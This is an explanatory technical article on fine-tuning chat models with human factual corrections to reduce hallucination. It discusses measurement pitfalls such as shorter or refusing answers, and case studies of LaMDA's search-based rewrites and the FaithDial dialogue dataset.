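# Fine-tuning chat models on human factual corrections to reduce hallucination

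## What fine-tuning on factual corrections is and how its effect is measured

A chat model is a language model that answers people's questions and requests. Its answers sometimes contain hallucinations, which are statements presented as fact that are false or not supported by a supplied source. Fine-tuning on factual corrections is one way to reduce them. People delete, replace or qualify the false and unsupported statements in the model's answers, and developers then train the model further on the repaired answers, which are called corrections.

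The results of fine-tuning on factual corrections are easy to misread. A model may make fewer false statements after this training simply because it writes less or declines more questions, and the usual scores rise in those cases too.

### Where supervised fine-tuning sits in a model's training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. During pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, and the training program adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities) so that it predicts each next token better. Most of what a model can recall about the world comes from this stage. The resulting model, called a base model, continues text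 fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a base model to answer prompts. Developers pair each prompt with a target answer and train the model to reproduce the target token by token. They usually add factual corrections at this stage, using the corrected answer as the target.

SFT is now an early and fairly short stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) documents the whole training of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two smaller stages, one on selected data and one on long documents. After that they went through SFT, then training on preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked better), and then reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is rewarded for good ones. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model,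 producing the base model took about 47 days and everything after it took about nine, including two for SFT and its evaluation. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) follows a similar order, except that after SFT the model writes its own answers and a larger model supplies token-by-token targets for them. Its SFT data mix human-written and model-made examples. Corrections would therefore be a small part of the training, and later stages can change the habits a model learns from them.

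### The correction loop

One round of the method goes as follows.

1. Developers choose prompts, ideally resembling what users ask.
2. The model writes a draft answer to each prompt.
3. An annotator splits the draft into atomic claims, single statements that a person can check, and compares each with a source such as an encyclopedia, search results or a document.
4. The annotator edits the unsupported claims and leaves the rest of the draft alone as far as possible.
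5. Developers fine-tune the model on the prompts and corrected answers.
6. They test the new model on prompts that were not in the training data, and may then collect fresh drafts and start again.

Most of a lightly edited correction is on-policy text, meaning text the model would be likely to produce, because the model wrote the draft. This advantage fades as training changes the model. *onPanda* (2026) proposes running a small training step after each new batch of annotations and having the updated model write the next drafts. The drafts should then contain fewer errors and annotation should take less work, though this is not a measured result.

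*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) separates three roles in correction: a model that drafts, a critic that finds faults, and a refiner that repairs either the text or the model. In the loop above, a person is the critic and repairs the text, and fine-tuning then repairs the model. The survey distinguishes this from post-hoc correction, which fixes an answer after the model has written it and leaves the parameters unchanged. Post-hoc correction improves only the answer being corrected, so fine-tuning is worthwhile if it improves answers that nobody has checked.

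Checking text for factual errors is difficult, partly because a sentence is too coarse a unit to judge. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Annotators also miss errors, which become training targets in a correction dataset. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers rechecked DeFacto, a human-annotated set of summaries, by having a model suggest possible errors and people judge the suggestions. They found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that the original annotators had passed as consistent with their sources.

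### Factuality and faithfulness

Whether an answer counts as an error depends on what the annotator compares it with. An answer is factual if it agrees with the real world, and faithful if a supplied source text supports it. It can have either property without the other. Suppose an article says the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo was signed in 1847, when the correct year is 1848. A summary that repeats the article's date is faithful but false. Changing the date to 1848 would make the summary true, but the article would no longer support it.

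*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the word hallucination to both kinds of failure, to answers that contradict themselves, and to claims that nobody can verify, though it acknowledges that other researchers disagree about the last group. *HalluLens* (2025) instead separates hallucination from factuality and judges some answers against the model's training data rather than the world. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) likewise uses the word only for answers that do not match the evidence the model should have used. Two papers that report a fall in hallucinations may therefore be measuring different things.

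Faithfulness and factuality corrections also teach different things. A faithfulness correction shows the model how to use text already in the prompt, while a factuality correction with no source attached requires it to recall something from its parameters or recognise that it cannot. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) accordingly has separate tests for answers from memory, from search and from a given document.

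### Three kinds of edit

Take a draft that reads "Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867." She was born in Warsaw. The annotator has three options:

- Delete the claim: "Marie Curie was born in 1867."
- Replace it with a true one: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867."
- Replace it with an admission of ignorance: "Marie Curie was born in 1867, but I am not sure where."

A false claim can be corrected by deleting it, replacing it with a true one, or replacing it with an admission of ignorance. A fact-checker would pass all three corrections, but they have quite different effects as training targets. Many deletions teach the model to write shorter answers. A true replacement keeps the detail but trains the model to produce a fact it has just got wrong. Admissions of ignorance teach the model to hedge and, if there are enough of them, to refuse questions, including ones it could have answered.

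Scoring rules also treat these edits unequally. The annotation guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) count a wrong answer given with visible uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination. A model that learned to write "possibly Kraków" would therefore be scored as hallucinating less, even if it was wrong just as often.

### What the training step does

SFT minimises a quantity called the loss. For a prompt *x* and a target answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, *StatLLaMA* (2026) gives it in the standard form, here for a single example:

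$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and *p* is the probability the model gives each target token, given the prompt and the preceding target tokens. The lower that probability, the more the token adds to the loss. Pre-training uses the same loss on far more text (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025).

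In the Curie example, the target is "Warsaw", treated here as a single token. If the model already gave Warsaw a probability of 0.6, the loss on that token is −log 0.6, or about 0.5. In that case, Kraków was a slip, and training makes the correct answer more likely. If the model gave Warsaw a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9, and training pushes the model towards a fact it had not learned.

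Suppose the rest of the target sentence has nine tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Together they add about 0.95 to the loss. Warsaw then accounts for roughly a third of the total in the first case and almost nine tenths in the second, where a single unfamiliar word dominates what the model learns from the example. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that such improbable target tokens disrupt what a model already does, whereas probable ones require hardly any change to the parameters. Experiments have found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can do harm.

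The formula includes neither a measure of truth nor the rejected draft. If the annotator had overlooked Kraków, the same calculation would have made Kraków more probable. The probability of Kraków falls only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one. This is one reason some researchers prefer preference training, where the rejected answer is part of the data. When the annotator deletes a false claim, the target contains no token in its place, so the model learns to go straight on to the next phrase or to stop.

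### Rating claims by hand and by machine

Researchers judge the other measures against human ratings. Min and colleagues had freelancers divide biographies into atomic claims and others label each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system that wrote it. The work cost about $4 per biography.

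Agreement between annotators depends heavily on how clear the reference is. The two *Halluscoring 2026* annotators worked from verified answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of only 0.50 between two members of its research team who independently labelled 300 claims. A difference of a few points between two models can be smaller than the disagreement between two careful annotators.

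Human checking costs $4 an answer, so most studies check answers automatically. The best-known measure is FActScore, the share of an answer's atomic claims that a reference source supports. Min and colleagues average this share over all the prompts that the model does not refuse. In their automatic version, one language model splits the answer into claims and another judges each claim using retrieved Wikipedia passages. The best variants came within two percentage points of the average score from human checking for each system tested.

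An automatic checker can get the average score right while misjudging many individual claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared automatic checkers with people who could search the whole internet. FActScore matched the human verdict on only 70% of claims, largely because it consults a single Wikipedia page and marks true claims as unsupported when that page omits them. Their own checker, which tries Wikipedia first and then a web search, matched on 89% and cost about seven cents an answer. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, on claims where both human raters agreed, the checker VeriScore was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Absolute scores therefore mean little unless the checker and the source it uses are named. Comparisons between models are more reliable if the same checker scored them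 all, although Amatya and colleagues found that changing the source could also change how the methods ranked.

### How a shorter or more evasive model gains

FActScore measures precision, the share of stated claims that are right, but not how much the answer covers. A toy test shows the consequence by comparing a model with two altered versions of itself. Each is asked for biographies of a famous person, a lesser-known one and an obscure one. The shorter version is made to stop after four claims, and the evasive version is made to refuse the prompt about the obscure person.

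| Model | Famous | Lesser-known | Obscure | True claims | False claims | Score, refusals left out | Score, refusals counted as fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 60% |
| Shorter | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 9 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| More evasive | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | refuses | 15 | 5 | 75% | 83% |

Both altered models score at least 15 points higher than the original, though neither has learned any facts. The evasive model may well be the better one to use, since its refusal omits seven false claims and three true ones. But it improved by refusing to answer, and the score alone doesn't show whether a model improved that way or through better recall.

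Longer responses can be less accurate. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, varying only the requested length, and found that 94.5% of the claims were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at around 500 words. Early errors did little to cause later ones. The main reason for the drop was that the longer biographies exhausted the model's most reliable information about a topic and went on to less certain details. If a correction study reports a four-point gain but not response length, shorter responses alone could explain the gain.

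Refusals can change the figures much more. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) counted refusals as fully supported when they scored three successive checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on biographies of 500 people. These checkpoints came from general post-training, not from factual corrections. After SFT, the model refused 9 prompts and had a FActScore of 34.7%. After preference training and reinforcement learning, it refused 229 and scored 72.4%. In the answers it did give, the supported share of claims rose less, from 30.7% to 51.8%. The number of supported claims rose only from 4,638 to 4,860, while the number of unsupported claims, calculated from those figures, fell from roughly 10,500 to 4,500.

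Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the score, which removes the direct bonus for refusing but keeps an indirect one. Models do worst on obscure people. In the 2023 tests, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer. A model that declines to answer about obscure people is therefore scored on easier questions. For this reason, Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims per answer next to the score.

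Another remedy is to include coverage in the score. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses, among other measures, F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and a simple form of recall. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by a fixed target K, capped at one. A low value of either lowers the score, and an answer with no supported claims gets zero. With K set at 10, the original model in the toy test scores 60%, the evasive one 50% and the shorter one 43%, which reverses the ranking. But the choice of K is arbitrary, and Amatya and colleagues found that a different K could shift the result by more than ten points for identical answers. Padding an answer with true but irrelevant claims can also raise F1@K. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against a list of facts that matter to the question, drawn from retrieved documents. None of these measures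 covers fluency, which needs a separate rating.

### Testing away from the training data

An out-of-distribution test uses topics, tasks or datasets that differ from the training data. A model fine-tuned on corrected biographies might improve only on biographies, or it might learn a habit, such as brevity, that makes its answers worse on some other tasks. The original FActScore cannot detect either problem because it covers only biographies checked against Wikipedia.

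Amatya and colleagues retrained one 8-billion-parameter chat model with each of five published factuality methods. The published gains had come from tests that each team chose for itself, whereas Amatya and colleagues used the same tests for all five. None of the methods uses human corrections; they rely on model-written answers, automatic scores and short reference answers from question sets. The model trained with FAITH, which uses short questions, averaged only 0.4 supported claims when asked for biographies, against 12.0 for the untrained model. Its precision was still the highest of the six models, 37.4% against 35.1%. KnowRL, also designed for short questions, made the biographies longer and lowered their precision to 28.1%. Across the four test sets, no method significantly outperformed the untrained model, apart from FAITH's very short answers and one small gain on biographies after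 irrelevant claims were removed. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on smaller budgets than the original papers, so larger runs might do better.

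## How crowdworkers rewrote LaMDA's answers with a search tool

LaMDA is a chat model that Google described in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it is an early large-scale case of people correcting a chat model's statements so that developers could train it on the corrections. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes three versions of the model, with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, pre-trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogues and other web text. The pre-trained models often made plausible statements that contradicted established sources. Google asked crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, to demonstrate how to check such statements.

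### How the workers checked and rewrote a statement

Some workers chatted with LaMDA and steered the conversation towards questions of fact, while others read records of earlier conversations. Both groups decided whether each of the model's statements needed an outside source. A statement didn't need one if it was about the character LaMDA was playing, such as "I baked three cakes last week", or if it was common knowledge, which meant that three different workers all knew it to be true. The worker marked these statements as good and moved on.

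If LaMDA wrote of the tennis player Rafael Nadal, "He is 31 years old right now," the worker would type a query such as "Rafael Nadal's age" into a toolset made up of a search system, a calculator and a translator. The toolset ran the query through all three and returned a list of short results, in this case "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". After as many queries as necessary, the worker would rewrite the statement as "He is 35 years old right now" and add the address of any web page used. Google kept the queries as well as the rewritten statement, so each example recorded how a person had found the answer. In some other correction datasets, the annotator works from a supplied text, so there is no search to record.

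Workers produced 4,000 dialogues with 40,000 turns this way. Many statements needed no change, so there were fewer corrections than turns, but Thoppilan and colleagues do not report how many. In another 1,000 dialogues, with 9,000 turns, workers labelled the model's own queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect.

### Training the model to search and revise

Google turned the workers' records into two training tasks. In the query task, the model receives the conversation and its own draft answer, and learns to output the marker "TS" (for toolset) followed by a search query. In the revision task, it also receives the query and the result, and learns to output either "User" followed by the corrected statement or "TS" followed by another query. When LaMDA is running, software reads the marker and sends the text to the tools or to the user. The loop ends when the model outputs "User" or reaches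 a limit on the number of queries.

Thoppilan and colleagues give an example from a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's draft stated that Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, but he was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. The model searched twice for "Miró and Gascoigne" and got two passages from a gallery's website, neither of which supported the claim. Its final answer replaced the false claim with an unrelated one that it could support with a link, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture.

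The search result also changes what the model has to learn from a correction. In LaMDA's revision task, the input already contains the "35", so the model doesn't have to recall it. A model that can copy from its input should assign the target a fairly high probability, so training is less likely to store Nadal's age in the parameters.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Thoppilan and colleagues define groundedness as the percentage of responses with claims about the external world in which authoritative external sources can support those claims. Despite the name, this is closer to factuality than to faithfulness, because the raters looked for sources themselves. Informativeness is the number of these supported responses as a percentage of all responses. "That's a great idea" has no effect on groundedness but lowers informativeness, so a model that kept to small talk would score badly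 on informativeness.

For the test, each model continued 784 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of dialogues between people on a wide range of topics. Three crowdworkers rated each response, and the majority rating was used. The last column of the table is informativeness divided by groundedness, which gives the approximate share of responses that made factual claims.

| Parameters | Training | Groundedness | Informativeness | Responses with factual claims |
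|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Pre-training only | 45.0% | 29.2% | 65% |
| 2 billion | All fine-tuning | 53.0% | 41.8% | 79% |
| 8 billion | Pre-training only | 47.1% | 29.5% | 63% |
| 8 billion | All fine-tuning | 64.6% | 50.2% | 78% |
| 137 billion | Pre-training only | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% |
| 137 billion | Quality and safety fine-tuning only | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% |
| 137 billion | All fine-tuning | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% |

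At every size, the fine-tuned model made factual claims more often and supported a larger share of them, so avoiding factual claims cannot explain the gains. Shorter responses might explain some of the gains, since a response with fewer claims is less likely to include an unsupported one. Thoppilan and colleagues do not report response lengths.

### How much the corrections contributed

Fine-tuning improved LaMDA's groundedness at every model size, adding 8.0 points at 2 billion parameters, 17.5 at 8 billion and 15.3 at 137 billion. Without fine-tuning, increasing the model from 2 to 137 billion parameters added 12.9 points. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 137-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

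Much of the fine-tuning didn't involve search. Google first trained LaMDA on workers' ratings of how sensible, specific, interesting and safe its responses were. The model could then score several candidate responses, discard the unsafe ones and choose the best of the rest. It also trained on 800,000 dialogue turns selected from its pre-training data using the same scores. This stage raised the largest model's groundedness by 10.0 points, almost two thirds of the total gain, before the model had trained on any rewritten answers. The search stage added the other 5.3 points.

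One likely reason is that raters had instructions to mark a response as not sensible if it seemed factually wrong. The quality ratings therefore contained some feedback about truth, although nobody had corrected the text.

The search stage raised informativeness more than groundedness, adding 11.8 of the 21.0 points. The informativeness gain is also more certain. If the two sets of 784 responses are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the search stage's effect is about 7 to 17 points for informativeness and about 0 to 10 for groundedness. Conversation quality hardly suffered, with the share of sensible responses falling from 92.8% to 92.3% while specific responses rose from 77.1% to 79.0% and interesting ones from 23.2% to 25.7%.

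These results don't show how much of the search stage's effect came from the rewritten answers, because the stage combined them with the 9,000 labelled turns and access to the tools. Thoppilan and colleagues did not test a model that had the tools but no training on rewritten answers, or one with the training but no tools. Their human comparison suggests that access matters a good deal. Crowdworkers writing their own responses made well-supported claims more often when they could use the toolset. The fully trained LaMDA was more informative than workers without the tools but far less informative than workers with them.

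### New facts or the habit of looking them up

Thoppilan and colleagues report that all their human-annotated fine-tuning data came to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data. That is under about 16 million words, and the factual corrections were only part of it. The set was too small to cover the facts users might ask about, and many of those facts change. A model that had memorised Nadal's age as 35 would be wrong after his next birthday, but one that looked it up would still be right. The training probably taught LaMDA to look things up far more than it taught new facts.

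This habit should also transfer better to unseen topics. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each can be in at most 2^(*bP*) different states. To memorise any possible set of facts, it needs a separate state for each set. If there are *N* names, and attribute *a* can take *V*ₐ values, then

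$$P \geq \frac{N}{b}\sum_a \log_2 V_a$$

A model that memorises the answers needs parameters in proportion to the number of names. A model that looks them up only has to recognise the attribute, copy the name from the question into a query, and copy the value from the result into the answer. This procedure is the same for every name, so a model of fixed size can handle any number of people.

Houliston and colleagues then trained small models on invented biographies, generated from templates with no human corrections. When the training set held fewer than about 1,000 facts, models with access to a database memorised the answers and did badly on databases they had not seen. With more facts, they learned to write queries that worked on new databases. Existing chat models of up to 8 billion parameters learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps, whereas memorising took longer as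 the number of facts grew.

The database in these experiments returned the right value whenever the query was well formed. Web search may not, so a model could carry the habit over to a new topic and still give a wrong answer. There is some evidence of transfer with ordinary questions, though again not from human corrections. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train models to search, reports an average improvement of 3.0% on question sets like those in the training data and 5.2% on others.

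Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA on conversations from a different dataset than the corrections, which makes it a partial out-of-distribution test. But they did not separate topics that workers had covered from topics they had not, so they did not directly test transfer to unseen topics. They also had LaMDA play Mount Everest, using one greeting message and no extra training to set up the role. Workers judged 65% of its messages helpful, meaning correct and useful, compared with 18% for the pre-trained model. For the role of a music recommender, the figures were 57% and 31%. Fine-tuning clearly carried over to new roles, but these figures again combine the effect of the corrections with that of the rest of the fine-tuning.

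### Remaining errors and the cost of the data

Even the best LaMDA model failed to support its claims in more than a quarter of the responses that contained claims. It gave a source in only 65% of the responses that needed one. When it played the role of Mount Everest, about 30% of its responses contained facts that workers could not trace to known sources.

Some of these errors show that a search tool helps little when the model uses it badly. Asked when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon, LaMDA twice answered correctly that he had not, then added that he had brought back moon rocks. Asked how many apples remain when someone with 184,624 gives away 18,371, it answered 164,292 instead of 166,253, which the calculator would have returned if LaMDA had sent it the right calculation. When the user reworded the question, LaMDA answered "6" and cited a web page. Thoppilan and colleagues concluded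 that their progress was limited to simple factual questions.

The LaMDA paper describes collecting the data as expensive, slow and complex, but does not say what the workers were paid. The researchers made only limited efforts to compare the workers' ratings with those of experts and to refine the instructions, and they did not study patterns of disagreement between workers. The scores rest on majority votes, so a two-to-one split counts the same as agreement among all three raters.

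### What later chat models kept

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a family of models that, like LaMDA, write their own search queries, give sources and run follow-up searches to check their answers. Gemini 2.5 alternates between searching and reasoning, whereas LaMDA drafted an answer before it searched. Gemini 2.5's developers also relied much more on reinforcement learning, including on tasks that require tools.

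Training has changed partly because complete human demonstrations of a search are expensive, according to *SAGE* (2026). Newer methods let the model try its own searches and reward it when its final answer matches a known one. People or other models still have to supply good questions and answers.

Writing a good query is still difficult. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; current version reports tests from August 2026) tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the option of searching. On questions about facts from before their training cut-off, search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73.1% to 86.8%. On questions whose answers had changed since the cut-off, no model exceeded 72%. When a model searched and still answered wrongly, the usual cause was a poor query or an unsuitable source. In fewer than a fifth of these failures, the model had found the right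 information but misused it.

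## How editing a dialogue dataset changed the chatbots trained on it

Google changed several parts of LaMDA's training at once, so its results do not isolate the effect of the rewritten answers. The FaithDial dataset (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) allows a closer comparison. To build it, crowdworkers edited the replies in an existing set of dialogues so that a supplied text supported each one. The researchers then trained the same models on the original replies and on the edited ones. People, not a chat model, wrote the original replies. Workers compared each reply only with the supplied text, so the edits concern faithfulness to that text rather than factuality.

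### Unsupported statements in the original dialogues

The dialogues came from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, the dataset that also provided the conversations for LaMDA's groundedness test. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) built it by pairing crowdworkers to chat about 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner. The other, the wizard, saw Wikipedia passages before each reply, picked a relevant sentence if there was one, and wrote a reply based on it. The researchers told wizards not to parrot the text and to present it in a fun and engaging way if they could. They collected 22,311 dialogues to train models to take the wizard's place.

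People trying to be engaging add opinions, anecdotes and facts from memory. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked two linguists to compare 200 of the wizards' replies with the sentences the wizards had picked. The linguists found unsupported content in 62% of the replies. Under the study's strict definition, anything the sentence did not support counted as a hallucination, including true statements, feelings and personal experiences. About half of the hallucinations were personal disclosures rather than factual errors.

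Models trained on such dialogues also produced unsupported content, often more than the dialogues contained. The audit covered two other datasets of human conversations, CMU-DoG (films) and TopicalChat (many subjects). The table gives the share of replies with unsupported content, from samples of about 200.

| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
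| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

With samples this small, differences of less than about nine points could be due to chance. GPT-2, a general-purpose language model, exceeded the human rate by more than that on all three datasets. DoHA, which processes the source text separately from the conversation, clearly did so only on TopicalChat. Dziri and colleagues suggested several causes but did not test them, including patterns learned in pre-training and the way models sample words.

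CTRL was the exception on Wizard of Wikipedia. The method, from *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) by Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, tags each training example for whether the reply avoids the first person, shares the source's wording and follows from the source. It then sets all the tags to the faithful values when the model generates replies. The linguists judged 42% of CTRL's replies faithful but unhelpful, mostly because the model had copied large parts of the source without adapting them to the conversation.

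### How the workers edited a reply

For FaithDial, ten trained workers, earning about $17 to $18 an hour, went through 5,649 of the Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues. They first labelled each wizard reply as supported, unsupported, vague or unhelpful. They then edited it according to these rules:

- Remove anything the supplied text does not support and replace it with something it does.
- Paraphrase the text instead of copying it.
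- If the text does not answer the question, admit ignorance and offer something relevant from the text.
- Keep the conversation going, which includes adding substance to a vague reply such as "That's nice" and making an unhelpful one respond to the other person.

In one dialogue, the apprentice wanted to learn to surf but was terrified of sharks, and asked whether the wizard surfed. The supplied text only defined surfing as riding the forward or deep face of a moving wave, usually towards the shore. The original wizard claimed to love surfing and called it exhilarating. In the edited version, the wizard replied that it could not surf because it was a virtual bot, sympathised about the sharks, and paraphrased the definition.

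After that edit, the apprentice's next question, about where the wizard liked to surf, no longer fit the conversation, so the worker changed it to ask whether there were any waves outside the ocean. The text for the next reply mentioned standing waves in lakes and rivers, and the wizard's edited reply suggested those. The original reply had invented a hidden cove nearby and placed most surfing waves in the Pacific, although the text mentioned only "the ocean".

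Workers edited 84.7% of the wizard replies (21,447) and 28.1% of the apprentices' messages. Editing the apprentices' messages kept the dialogues coherent, but it could also make them easier than real ones. For example, the supplied text could answer the apprentice's new question about waves, but real users often ask questions that the supplied text can't answer.

Three new workers then judged 500 of the edited replies, and by majority vote 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset. Dziri and colleagues could not directly measure whether two workers would make the same edit, so they measured agreement on the labels, which was substantial (a kappa of 0.75 for the type of support).

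The third rule introduced many admissions of ignorance. In a sample of 45 dialogues, 48% contained a question that could not be answered from the text, and about a third of the wizard's replies in those dialogues became such admissions. Half of the admissions followed factual questions about the topic, and the rest followed personal questions or requests for an opinion.

### Human ratings after training

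Dziri and colleagues used SFT to train several small models, mainly Google's T5 (2019), with the conversation and the supplied text as input and the wizard's reply as the target. For each version, three people rated 200 replies to test dialogues from 1 to 4 on cooperativeness (whether the reply followed from the conversation and tried to help), engagement and rewording of the source.

| Training of T5 | Hallucination | Cooperativeness | Engagement | Rewording |
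|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| Original replies, ignoring those the model found hardest to predict | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.83 | 1.87 |
| Original replies with CTRL tags | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Edited replies | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| Original replies, then edited replies | 20.9% | 3.59 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

Training on edited replies instead of the originals more than halved hallucination and increased cooperativeness and engagement. Vague replies also fell from 2.2% to 1.4%, so the model did not reduce hallucination by being vaguer. Adding contrastive training, which shows the model unsupported replies as well as good ones, lowered hallucination slightly further, to 19.9%.

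The gains in conversation quality are less certain than they look. Raters scored conversation quality only for replies they had already judged faithful, which excluded more than half of the replies from the model trained on the original dataset. That model's most engaging replies may have been ones in which it invented information. At least one printed score must also be wrong, since 0.92 is below the scale's minimum.

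Shorter replies are unlikely to explain the fall in hallucination. In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained another small model, DialoGPT, separately on FaithDial and Wizard of Wikipedia. The FaithDial version's replies were only about 2% shorter on average.

Developers would normally add corrections to a model that has already learned from less careful text, as in the last row of the table. Training first on the original dialogues did no visible harm as long as the edited ones came last. Mixing the two sets may work less well. When Baheti and colleagues did that, an automatic faithfulness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

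Dziri and colleagues also tested 200 questions that the supplied text could not answer. A model trained on FaithDial replied appropriately to 83.2% of them, compared with 33.3% for one trained on the original dialogues. The two models also used different training methods, so the data may not explain the whole difference. The test did not measure whether the FaithDial model also claimed ignorance when the text contained the answer.

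### Why the automatic scores looked better

Dziri and colleagues also trained a classifier, which they call a critic, to decide whether a supplied text supports a reply. By this classifier's measure, training on edited replies cut T5's hallucination rate from 46.5% to 4.3%. That is a fall of 91%, compared with 58% in the human ratings.

The critic learned from the same annotations as the chatbots. Its 14,000 examples of hallucination were original wizard replies, and its 20,000 faithful examples included replies the workers had edited. The critic could therefore have learned to recognise the style of the edits as well as their accuracy, and a chatbot trained on the edits would write in that style.

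The critic also ignores the conversation. In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) trained the dialogue model GODEL on FaithDial with every earlier message removed, including the question it was supposed to answer. GODEL could do little but paraphrase the supplied text, and the critic gave it a hallucination rate of 0.0%. FaithDial is still used as a test, though not always with its own critic. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026), for example, uses Claude as the judge and also accepts facts from earlier in the conversation.

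### Transfer to two other datasets

In an out-of-distribution test, Dziri and colleagues ran the FaithDial-trained T5 on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat without further training. They compared it with T5 models trained on each of those datasets. Human raters again judged 200 replies from each model.

| Test dataset | Training dataset | Hallucination | Cooperativeness | Engagement | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
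| TopicalChat | TopicalChat | 71.4% | 3.53 | 2.56 | 2.01 |
| TopicalChat | FaithDial | 41.0% | 3.07 | 2.20 | 3.44 |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 3.43 | 1.57 | 2.51 |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 48.4% | 3.29 | 2.14 | 3.23 |

The FaithDial model hallucinated less, by 30 points on TopicalChat and 20 on CMU-DoG. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference, even with the small samples. Its replies also reworded the source more.

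Cooperativeness fell on both datasets. According to the published scores, engagement fell on TopicalChat but rose on CMU-DoG, although the paper's text reports that it fell on both.

Longer source texts made this test harder. They averaged about 300 words in TopicalChat and 215 in CMU-DoG, compared with 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia. The FaithDial model's faithfulness to the source carried over to these datasets, but much less reliably. It hallucinated in 24.2% of its replies on the full Wizard of Wikipedia test set, and at roughly twice that rate on CMU-DoG.

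The critic's estimates of the FaithDial model's hallucination rate were also unreliable here. They were too low on CMU-DoG (21.8%, compared with 48.4% in human evaluation) and too high on TopicalChat (59.3%, compared with 41.0%).

### Bad data or good corrections

FaithDial's models outperformed models trained on dialogues in which well over half the replies contained unsupported content, so part of their advantage must come from avoiding that content. On CMU-DoG, the model trained on that dataset wrote replies that shared almost no words with the source text, which suggests that it had learned to ignore the text. Beating such a model is easier than improving a chat model that already tends to use the text it is given.

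One way to separate the two effects is to reduce the influence of the bad replies without adding any edited ones. Deleting the bad replies would leave little to train on. Rashkin and colleagues found that 44% of the wizards' training replies were in the first person, and a classifier judged that only 23% followed from the source. The T5 ratings above include two alternatives that use all or most of the dialogues. Ignoring the hardest examples removed 13.3 points of hallucination and CTRL removed 11.6, while training on edited replies removed 32.6. Both alternatives also left the replies less cooperative. By this comparison, training on the workers' edits helped considerably more than just reducing the influence of the bad replies.

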